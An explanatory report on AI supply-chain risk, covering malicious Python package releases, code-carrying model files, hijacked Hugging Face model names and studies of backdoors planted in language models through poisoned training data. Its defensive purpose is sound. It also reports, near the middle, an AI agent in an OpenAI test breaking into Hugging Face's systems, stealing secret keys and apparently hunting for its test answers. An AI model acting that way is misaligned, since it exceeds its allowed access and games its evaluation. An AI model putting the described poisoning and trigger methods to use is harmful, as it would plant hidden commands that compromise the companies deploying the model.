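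The number of dependencies also matters. In May 2026, attackers in another campaign planted malicious code in more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official Python library for Mistral's models. LiteLLM can send requests to those models, but it was unaffected because its developers had written their own connection instead of installing Mistral's library.

### Safer publishing

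PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, in which a project registers its build pipeline instead of storing a permanent key. When the pipeline requests permission to publish, PyPI checks where the request comes from and issues a credential that soon expires. In March this would have left no permanent PyPI key for the malicious Trivy to steal. In October the attacker used other long-lived credentials, the master key and the GitHub tokens, to take control of LiteLLM's registered pipeline. The check gave no protection because the request to publish came from that pipeline.

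Isolated builds had a similar result. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in an environment without publishing keys in March, the scanner could have stolen much less. Isolation was in place by October, but it does little against an attacker who can rewrite the instructions for each stage. Requiring two people to approve a release doesn't help either when one attacker has both people's tokens. The laptop rule might have worked better because it also required a particular device, but the attacker might have been able to use the owner's token to change that rule too.

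A signature shows which process produced a file, so an attacker who hijacks that process can produce a valid signature. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored signing key, which prevents theft of the key but not this kind of attack. The accompanying build records can be more useful. In October, the record for the Docker image listed the lookalike repository as its source. A customer's software could have rejected the image by comparing that name exactly with the expected one, but the image would have passed a check for a valid signature alone.

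Both LiteLLM attacks also depended on slow or incomplete revocation of credentials. Aqua left some credentials active while it replaced others, and LiteLLM forgot to revoke a key that it had already identified as exposed. Customers also need to revoke credentials after an attack, because removing the malicious version doesn't disable those it has already sent out. LiteLLM therefore told October's victims to change every password and key that the affected machine could reach. Aqua's experience suggests revoking all the old credentials at once.

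### Pinning

Customers who had already pinned an earlier version were protected in both attacks. The table compares pinning with other ways to obtain LiteLLM, based on accounts from LiteLLM and IT-Administrator.

| How the customer obtained LiteLLM | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version from PyPI while the malicious release was available | At risk | At risk |
| An earlier version, already pinned | Safe | Safe |
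| Official Docker image under a label such as "latest" | Safe | At risk |
| Built from the official source code on GitHub | Safe | Safe |

LiteLLM says its Docker image was safe in March because the build used pinned dependencies and did not install the malicious PyPI releases. But Dholakia and Jaff acknowledge that the keys for publishing Docker images were in the same environment as the PyPI key. If TeamPCP had used those keys to replace the official image, the pinned dependencies would not have protected users. In October the attacker controlled the process that built the images, so the malicious version went out as both a PyPI package and a Docker image.

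Customers who want this protection have to pin the packages they chose and also the packages those depend on, called transitive dependencies. LiteLLM warned in March that other packages, including agent frameworks, could install it as an unpinned transitive dependency. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package in an application, including transitive dependencies. A list of version numbers without hashes is not a lock file.

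The same applies to build tools and container images. Version labels on GitHub and Docker can be moved to different contents, as the Trivy attack showed, so a pin should use a hash of the contents. Even then, a team that updated its pin during the October attack could have recorded the hash of the malicious file.

### Waiting and patching

To avoid that mistake, a company can refuse any release that is less than, say, three days old. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown, and common Python installers can apply it automatically. A one-day cooldown would have been long enough in both LiteLLM attacks, provided it also covered Docker images.

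A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the malware before it ends. In October, security companies found it almost immediately. In March, the first report came 79 minutes after the upload and followed a crash that the attackers had not intended. Malware that didn't cause a crash might have gone unnoticed for more than three days. A cooldown therefore greatly reduces the risk from conspicuous attacks but protects less against careful ones.

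Waiting to install new releases also delays genuine fixes. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed several serious flaws in its software, including one in the code that checks users' keys. A company that waited three days to install that fix would have stayed vulnerable for three more days. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this delay more dangerous because a public fix can serve as an "immediate blueprint" for an attack.

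LiteLLM distributes the most urgent fixes privately before it publishes them. Organisations with access to the private registry get time to update, while everyone else remains vulnerable without knowing it. Those other users will probably need to update quickly once the public version appears, which makes it harder to justify a fixed waiting period before installing new releases.

PyPI suggests combining a cooldown on new releases with vulnerability scanning, so that security fixes can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already allow this by default. The exception should depend on an advisory from a vulnerability database the company trusts, because an attacker who controls a package can easily write release notes that describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

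Before installing an urgent fix, a company can also compare the package with the project's public source code. This would have exposed both attacks, because the malicious code was in the published packages but not in LiteLLM's official source. LiteLLM made the same comparison after March to check its older releases. Packages often contain compiled or generated files that the source does not, so somebody still has to examine the differences.

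## How can a downloaded model file carry a security flaw?

Some model file formats can hold code as well as numbers, and that code runs with the same permissions as the program that loads the file. Developers may be less wary of a model file from a stranger than of a software package, because the file looks more like a very large table of numbers than something that runs code.

### Why loading a model can run code

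During training, a model's weights are in memory alongside labels, settings and other Python objects. To save the model, a developer writes these objects to a file. PyTorch has long used pickle for this, the same format that made the internal messages of vLLM and SGLang unsafe.

When a model is saved as a pickle file, Python loads it by carrying out the steps in the file. Some steps call functions, because Python can't rebuild certain objects without them, and an attacker can add a step that calls a harmful function. The attack then happens during loading, before the program has a model to test. The weights in the file can still be good, so the model works as advertised and nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

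Some tools for smaller models have the same weakness. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that the documentation for joblib, a Python library developers use to save and load models, warns users never to load files from untrusted sources.

Harmful code can also be part of the model's own calculations. TensorFlow can save these calculations together with the weights, and an attacker can hide an extra operation among them. This operation may run only when the model answers a request, long after someone has loaded the file.

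### Formats that hold only weights

Safetensors is a format for arrays of numbers, along with their names and dimensions. By design, it has no way to make the loading program call a function, so it can't execute code, as the security blog Hive Security explains. PyTorch's weights-only option offers similar protection for older files by rebuilding the weights but blocking arbitrary code in the file from running.

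If a model is available only as a pickle file, a company can convert it to safetensors. This usually requires loading the original, so the company should convert it on an isolated machine with no credentials or customer data.

To load a working model, a program needs the weights as well as a configuration file and code that specify how the layers fit together. The code usually comes with a library such as Transformers, but some of it may come from whoever uploaded the model.

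### Code in the rest of the repository

A model on Hugging Face is a repository, a folder with a version history, and uploaders can include program code in it. They may need to do this if Transformers doesn't yet support their model's design. Transformers runs this code only if the developer loading the model turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The uploader's code can then do anything the developer's own program can do, even if the weights are in safetensors.

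The setting also applies to code added to the repository after the developer turns it on. A developer might read the repository's code in March, find nothing wrong and turn the setting on. If the serving program downloads the repository again in June, it runs any code the uploader has added since, unless the developer pinned the version they read.

Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research on malicious configuration files that trigger code during loading, even though nobody has changed the model file itself. Configuration files seem safer than model files because they are short and readable, and most contain only settings such as the number of layers.

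The library that loads the model can have flaws too. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes flaws that an attacker could exploit with a specially made model in software from NVIDIA, Salesforce and the researchers behind the FlexTok project. NVIDIA rated its flaw as high severity and fixed it in version 2.3.2 of NeMo, its toolkit for building models. The other two had fixed theirs by the end of July 2025. A company with an old copy of such a library has to update it, because deleting a malicious model doesn't fix the flaw in the library.

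### What a file scanner can detect

Hugging Face shows users results from outside scanners, including those of the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025, Protect AI had completed four million scans across 1.4 million repositories. Its scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for suspicious contents, such as a step that calls a function no model should need. It also looks for unsafe operations that would run when the model is used, and for changes to the model's structure that would alter its output when a trigger appears.

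Researchers have found ways to get harmful files past scanners. These scanners also don't detect data poisoning, because its effects are in the weights' values.

A correct warning may also go unread. Hugging Face displays it on the model's web page, but a serving program can download the model by name without anyone opening that page. A developer who copied the name from a tutorial may not have seen the page.

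### Where flagged models turn up

Nguyen, Le and Babar studied how widely flagged models spread. They searched GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database listed in January 2026. They also searched Hugging Face for models that others had fine-tuned from them and for Spaces, the applications that users host on the site.

The main example is a classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative. People have downloaded it more than 655,000 times. Protect AI flagged it because loading its pickle file could run code. The table compares the totals for all flagged models with those for the classifier.

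| Place | All flagged models | The sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories | 449 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 models; 185 packages from 111 repositories | 5 repositories that publish container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 models with 419 derivatives | 24 derivatives |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 models in 1,239 applications | 82 applications |

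The most common flagged model on GitHub is a tiny one that Hugging Face made to test its own software, and developers mostly use it in automated tests. It appears in 350 of the 5,040 repositories, so excluding it would reduce the total by at most 7%. But its inclusion shows that a flag does not prove a model is dangerous. The paper refers at one point to "confirmed malicious artifacts", which does not accurately describe this test model.

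The count also includes any repository with a file that contains a flagged name. When the researchers kept only non-test Python code, 817 repositories remained, about 16% of the total. This is a better estimate of how many projects might load a flagged model, because Python was the main language in the collection. Some of the other repositories may only mention one in a list or a manual.

The figure of 185 packages also calls for caution, because a repository can mention a flagged model without its packages containing or loading it. For example, the repository for Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office work, includes a Hugging Face plugin that refers to the sentiment classifier. The plugin is written in TypeScript, while pickle is a Python format, so the plugin may well run the model on Hugging Face's servers and never open the file on a customer's machine.

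The evidence is stronger for the hosted applications, because some of the 82 load the classifier directly. If the file contained harmful code, that code would run on Hugging Face's servers, not on visitors' computers. A company that copied an application's code onto its own server would run the harmful code there.

### What a fine-tuned copy inherits

Only four of the classifier's 24 derivatives use safetensors. The others kept the older format, and several triggered warnings about their pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the flaw may have spread to them.

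It probably spreads less easily than this implies. A person who fine-tunes a model loads the original file, trains the model further and saves the result as a new file. If the original contains a harmful step, that step runs on the person's machine during loading. It would not normally end up in the new file, because PyTorch writes a fresh list of steps from the objects in memory. The greater danger is to the machine that does the fine-tuning, although malicious code on that machine could of course tamper with whatever it saves. (Behaviour that someone has trained into the weights is a different matter, since fine-tuning starts from those weights.)

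The totals fit this explanation but don't prove it. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 were also flagged, though that number may be too low because nobody had scanned most of the classifier's derivatives. Of the flagged models, 3,765 have a listed parent model, but the parent was also flagged in only 57 cases. Either the suspicious contents usually enter when somebody adapts and saves a model, or the scanner has missed many of the parent models.

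The classifier's 24 derivatives account for just over half of the downloads the study counted for all derivatives of flagged models (11,925 of 22,963). Most of these derivatives therefore have very few users.

### How developers load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from the 817 repositories to see what developers do with a flagged model. They replaced each flagged name with the same marker and turned the code into graphs that show how information moves from one operation to the next. An algorithm then searched the graphs for patterns that recurred around the marker. It found 809, which the researchers reduced to 195 by removing those contained in larger ones.

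In many of these patterns, the code passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it. In others, the code first stores the name in a variable or passes it through one of the project's own functions. Some load the model only under a certain condition, such as when the disk has no copy yet. None of these conditions related to security. The researchers found no pattern in which the code checked a file's hash, confirmed who had published it or removed unsafe contents.

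This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but the method would have missed some of them. The algorithm kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each library, so a check that only a few developers wrote would not appear. The researchers also removed most text strings from the graphs before the search. A developer who pins a model normally writes the version's hash into the code as a string, so the patterns could hardly have shown it. The files also would not include checks that a company makes elsewhere, such as on an internal server that stores approved models. Nguyen and colleagues accept that validation may not be entirely absent.

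They also compared the reason for each flag with the way the code loaded the model. A pickle flag, for instance, matters only if a program loads the pickle file without protection. They identified 554 relevant loading steps and judged 553 of them vulnerable:

- 272 used functions that the researchers considered to have no safeguard against harmful pickle files.
- 261 used functions that have a safeguard, but the developer had turned it off or had not mentioned it.
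- 20 loaded Keras or TensorFlow models that could run unsafe operations.

The rate of over 99% is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the researchers had already left out code that only downloads models. They checked pickle flags only in the three most common libraries to which such flags apply, and flags for unsafe operations only in Keras and TensorFlow. The group of 261 also combines cases where developers turned a safeguard off, and so clearly accepted the risk, with cases where they left the setting out and got the library's default, which may be safe and can change between versions. The clearest cases are 48 loading steps in which the developer had turned on `trust_remote_code` for a flagged model.

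Even then, the program does harm only if the repository contains something harmful. Nguyen and colleagues read code without running it, and they describe their results as potential exposure. They report no attack through the sentiment classifier or any other model on the list.

The study can't show how common the problem is inside companies either. Public GitHub repositories include student exercises and abandoned experiments, while most business software is private. Companies may review their models more carefully than students do, or they may have copied code written by students. The count also misses programs that read a model's name from a settings file or build it while running.

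The most useful finding for a company may be that so many projects, including Keras, TensorFlow and Ultralytics, fetch models through the same few Hugging Face download functions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these functions should warn the user, or ask for approval, before they fetch a flagged model. The insurer could do something similar now by letting its servers download models only from an internal store.

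### When a model's name changes hands

In all of this code, the developer identifies a model by its name. On Hugging Face, that name consists of the name of the account that published the model and the model's own name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can then register the account's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how an attacker could use this to take over a model name that other people's programs still request.

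Suppose a small firm publishes a model for reading medical bills, and an insurer's code downloads it by name. The firm then closes and deletes its account. The download fails, so the insurer's developers may notice and choose another model. If they don't, an attacker can register the firm's old account name and upload a different model under the same model name. The next time the insurer's server requests the model, it gets the attacker's version.

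A takeover is harder to notice if another company buys the firm and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the insurer's code keeps working. If the buyer later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and the insurer's requests go to the attacker's model without any interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered models from Hugging Face whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that would connect back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained control of the environments that ran them. On Google's service, this was a container with limited access to anything else. On Microsoft's,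 they obtained the permissions of the deployed model, which could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's account.

Customers of such a service would have chosen the model from a catalogue run by a company they trust, and might never have visited Hugging Face. Google's catalogue marked the models as verified, but this meant only that they could run on Vertex AI, a much weaker assurance than many customers would assume.

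The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could register. They don't report any criminal use of the method, and their employer sells security assessments, but both demonstrations worked on major commercial services. Google has scanned for abandoned models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

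Safetensors would not have solved this problem, because an attacker who controls the name can also use the safe format to upload a model that gives bad answers.

Pinning a model to a particular version works better. Hugging Face lets developers request a version by its commit hash, an identifier that the repositories' version-control system, Git, calculates from their contents. An attacker's new repository would not contain that version, so the download should fail instead of delivering the wrong model. Nguyen and colleagues write that AI developers have no mechanism for tying a model's name to a verified hash. A pinned commit provides much of the protection such a mechanism would, but only when developers specify one.

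A pin can't bring back a model that its owner has deleted. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend scanning the model and keeping a copy in company-controlled storage. They also advise companies to search their code for model names, including in default settings, comments and example notebooks, where people tend to overlook them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who could change files on Hugging Face itself could tamper with a model without waiting for an abandoned name. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the site's internal systems during a test that OpenAI was running. It got in by using a malicious dataset to exploit the software that Hugging Face uses to process uploads. One weakness let the agent read files on the machine that processed the dataset, including secret keys. Another let it run code through a template in the dataset's configuration,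 much as a malicious configuration file in a model repository can run code on a customer's machine. Hugging Face has since closed the routes that the agent used to get in.

In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or applications. It made a stronger claim about its container images and published packages, which it described as "verified clean". The difference matters to customers who download models, because a search that finds no tampering is weaker evidence than a check of every file.

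Hugging Face gave a firmer account eleven days later in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. According to that summary, the customer content that the agent accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently related to the test. The company reported that no other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages were affected.

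Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package left the company doesn't show that the agent was unable to publish one. Still, the agent seems to have been looking for the answers to its test, which would have given it little reason to alter other people's models. Together with Hugging Face's investigation, this makes widespread tampering unlikely.

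A company that recorded the hashes of its models before July doesn't have to depend on that judgement. It can download the same versions again and compare their hashes with its records. A match would show that the files have not changed. A company that first downloaded a model after the break-in would need an earlier hash or copy from someone else.

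## Can outsiders plant behaviour in a model through its training data?

An outsider can influence a model without touching its files, by publishing text that its developer later collects for training. In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents, and one planted command survived all the later training that turned a raw model into an agent. But the models were small, and the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to get enough text past the developer's filters.

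### How public text enters a training set

Pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers get most of this text from crawls, in which a program visits web pages and saves copies, and nobody can read it all.

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could change the data.

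One attack targets datasets that are only lists of web addresses, as many collections of captioned images are. If the owner of a site stops paying for its domain name, anybody can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the researchers priced. New datasets were vulnerable too. The images in COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of them were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

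To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 of the roughly 400 million images in their own copy of a dataset and trained an image-recognition model on it. The model misidentified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

An attacker could also plant text through Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The program that makes these snapshots copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before the program reached it. The edit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer then removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the edit history that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of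 the English articles in a snapshot. Wikipedia would probably block the attacker's accounts long before they had edited that many.

Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training set. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comment sections on ordinary pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies, posting nothing online. They then put the pages through the same processing steps that Dolma 3's developers used.

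| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would have to attempt roughly 190,000 to get 250 into the final dataset. That overstates the work, since most attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, and an attacker could skip such pages. But many sites block automated comments, and the researchers couldn't measure this from saved copies. The planted comments were also short, averaging under 40 words.

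Attackers cannot use advertisements to insert text into the Common Crawl dataset, because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to publish an unrealistic amount to reach it.

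In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They gave models of every size about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each combination three times.

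Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

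The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest models saw and 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest saw. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest models.

This is strong evidence that more clean data doesn't dilute this kind of poison, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It doesn't show that 250 documents can plant every kind of behaviour, because gibberish is probably among the easier things to teach a model. Gibberish is also easy to notice, though it could still be a nuisance, for example if the insurer's assistant produced it whenever a claim contained a certain phrase.

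Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. When they continued training on clean data only, the backdoor gradually weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the training, in a pattern they could not explain.

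After pretraining a commercial model, developers always train it further, starting with how to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The study did not test whether its pretraining backdoors would survive this further training, and the researchers say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

The researchers tested poisoned fine-tuning data on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They tried to make the models answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

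The insurer therefore can't protect its fine-tuned model just by adding more good claims to the data. Its labelling contractor is a more serious risk than its claimants, because a contractor may write both the example questions and the answers, while a claimant controls only the text of the claim.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The models first imitated good examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised tasks that a program could check.

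The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files one month and delete them the next.

The researchers compared two types of trigger. The first was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a support ticket. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee of that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need to do anything once the model was in use. The agents also reacted to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned training data.

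Each agent received about 1,000 prompts for each trigger and answered every prompt 32 times. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if at least one of the 32 answers contained the planted command. The table also shows how often a single answer contained it. All figures are averages of three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size | At least once in 32 tries | In a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
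| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try measure makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, because the attacker needs only one success. The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 tries produced the command. The share of individual answers that contained it was closer to half. For the rare string, the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. The command appeared within 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts, but it would have appeared on more than a third if the successes had been spread evenly.

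The researchers counted commands that appeared in an agent's answer, whether or not they were run. Another model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands for the file path and 93.7% of those for the rare string would have worked.

Two controls make it fairly certain that the poison caused this behaviour. Models trained the same way without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks. When the researchers removed the rare string from the prompts used to test it, at most 0.06% of answers contained the command.

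The poison also left ordinary test scores almost unchanged. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On command-line tasks, the finished poisoned agents gave exactly the expected command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. A customer who compared these scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor (a later section covers tests designed to find one). The low command-line scores also show that these agents were much weaker than anything a company would buy.

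Graf and colleagues planted a different kind of behaviour, and fine-tuning removed most of it from their largest model. They taught models to favour one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another, with no trigger. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the promoted company 71.5% of the time after pretraining, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the planted preference than smaller ones, whereas the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with model size.

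The form of the poison may explain part of the difference. Graf and colleagues used questions with answers. When Hu and colleagues also tried imitation conversations, the 4-billion-parameter agents produced the command on only 3.2% of the file-path prompts. The rate was 92.7% with documents that described the command in ordinary prose, as if it were a routine procedure. Hu and colleagues argue that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of answering in a certain way but don't correct something the model has learned as a fact.

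The two studies also measured success differently, and neither was designed to determine why a planted behaviour survives. For now, a model's size is a poor guide to whether later training will remove such behaviour.

### Whether 250 documents could backdoor an agent

The evidence doesn't support combining the two best-known results to conclude that 250 web pages could make an agent run an attacker's commands.

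The 92.7% result took far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. It used 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 short documents, which was 0.1% of the 100 billion total. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string. At 0.0005% (2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens), the agent produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, a much weaker effect than Souly and colleagues got with a similar amount of text. At 0.01%, with 20 times as much poison, the figure was 0.8%. Each result comes from one training run, so the difference between 1.4% and 0.8% is probably chance.

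These runs all used 100 billion tokens, so halving the number of poisoned documents also halved their share of the training data. The runs can't show whether the number or the share matters, and therefore don't test the claim that attackers need a near-constant number of poisoned documents.

A smaller set of runs in the paper's appendix comes closer, because the training data grew with the model. The finished agent never produced the command in any of the five runs with 250 documents. This doesn't refute Souly and colleagues, because the documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each, and 250 of them contained only an eighth as much text as theirs. The behaviour was also more complicated, and the agents went through three stages of clean training before they were tested.

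With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results were 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the medium and 0.8% for the large. These results show no clear pattern, and a single run of each size isn't enough to establish one. In the main experiment, three runs of the medium model intended to be equivalent ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% with the file-path trigger.

The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a reason not to judge the threat from poisoned documents by their share of the training data. It is still unknown how many documents an attacker would need in order to plant a useful command in a finished agent.

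### False claims without a trigger

Poison can also change a model's answers for everyone, which would suit an attacker who wants to spread a false belief.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with false medical articles in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. A medical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, notes that the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

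Alber and colleagues had a commercial model write 50,000 such articles for less than $100, so 2,000 would cost about $4. Getting them into a training set would be much harder for an attacker. The researchers skipped that step by feeding the articles straight into the training program.

The researchers considered where an attacker might publish misinformation. They used the Pile, a public dataset that combines about 22 collections, and sorted these by how easily an outsider could add misinformation. They classed PubMed's medical literature as stable because experts review it. They also classed Wikipedia as stable because volunteers police it, though they acknowledged that a well-timed edit could get through. The vulnerable collections included Common Crawl, GitHub and the question site Stack Exchange. Most mentions of medical terms came from PubMed, but a significant share came from Common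 Crawl.

The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers tested how they continued a piece of text, without training them to be assistants first. The brand preferences that faded during fine-tuning suggest that some of this effect might fade too. Even a small remaining effect could matter to an insurer whose assistant summarises medical claims, because it could occur without a trigger.

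### What filtering can catch

Developers filter web text mainly to remove junk, but attackers can plant text that is well written. In the comment experiment, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same pages with their original comments. The filters rejected most of the pages with or without the planted comments, which made little difference to the pass rate.

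Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, had no effect on the planted comments, probably because the software compared whole pages and the rest of each page was unique. A tool that compared paragraphs might catch a comment posted thousands of times, but an attacker could vary the wording.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting might therefore stop the gibberish backdoor but let through much of the medical misinformation.

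A filter for poisoned documents would have to catch nearly all of them. If 2,500 reached the filter and it removed 90%, the remaining 250 would match the number that worked in the gibberish experiment. The prose that Hu and colleagues used also contains little that a filter could detect, especially when the trigger is an ordinary file path.

It may be easier to filter by source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or treating a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since the last crawl. Developers can also give less weight to anonymous web text and more to sources they trust, though this would leave them less text to train on.

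The attacks through expired domains and Wikipedia have more exact remedies. The publisher of an image dataset can include a hash of every image for the download tool to check. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, publishers added hashes to six datasets. However, a strict check also rejects images that websites have changed innocently, for example by resizing them. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded more than half of them.

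Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply volunteers' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimate that waiting a day would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy works for the web in general, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no volunteers check every change.

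The insurer can't apply any of these filters to a base model that somebody else has already trained. But it can restrict what an agent built on the model does, which Hu and colleagues consider the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the planted command does nothing until the agent's software executes it, so the insurer could run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only certain commands and have a person approve risky ones.

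### Whether this could happen to a commercial model

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that was turned into an agent had 4 billion. Leading commercial models are much bigger and train on far more text. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack was more successful on larger models in their main experiment. Three small models are weak evidence for that prediction, particularly since the brand preferences showed the opposite trend. Many developers also finish pretraining with a phase of higher-quality data, and nobody knows how that would affect a backdoor.

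The amount of poison needed is a bigger obstacle, and it makes the most frightening result for agents the least practical to reproduce. Poisoning 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set would take 10 billion tokens, or 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. Suppose, more favourably for the attacker, that only the number of documents matters and 500,000 would be enough. At the 0.13% rate from the comment experiment, the attacker would still have to try nearly 400 million pages chosen at random. Getting 2,500 documents in would take about two million attempts, but that amount of poison worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Attackers could publish on their own websites instead, and the rate for those may be quite different.

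Evidence of real attacks is scarce. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found one, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. Those checks used data from 2022 and did not cover the text that language models learn from. The later experiments all used poisoned data the researchers made themselves, so they provide no confirmed case in a commercial model either.

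The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because few companies publish their training data and a backdoor could stay hidden for a long time. But criminals who want to run commands on a company's servers have had quicker ways. The March attack on LiteLLM needed only one stolen key and reached customers' machines the same day. An attacker who poisons web pages has to wait months for a developer to crawl them and train a model, and can't tell whether the attack worked until the model is released.

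## What do ordinary defects in training data do to a model's output?

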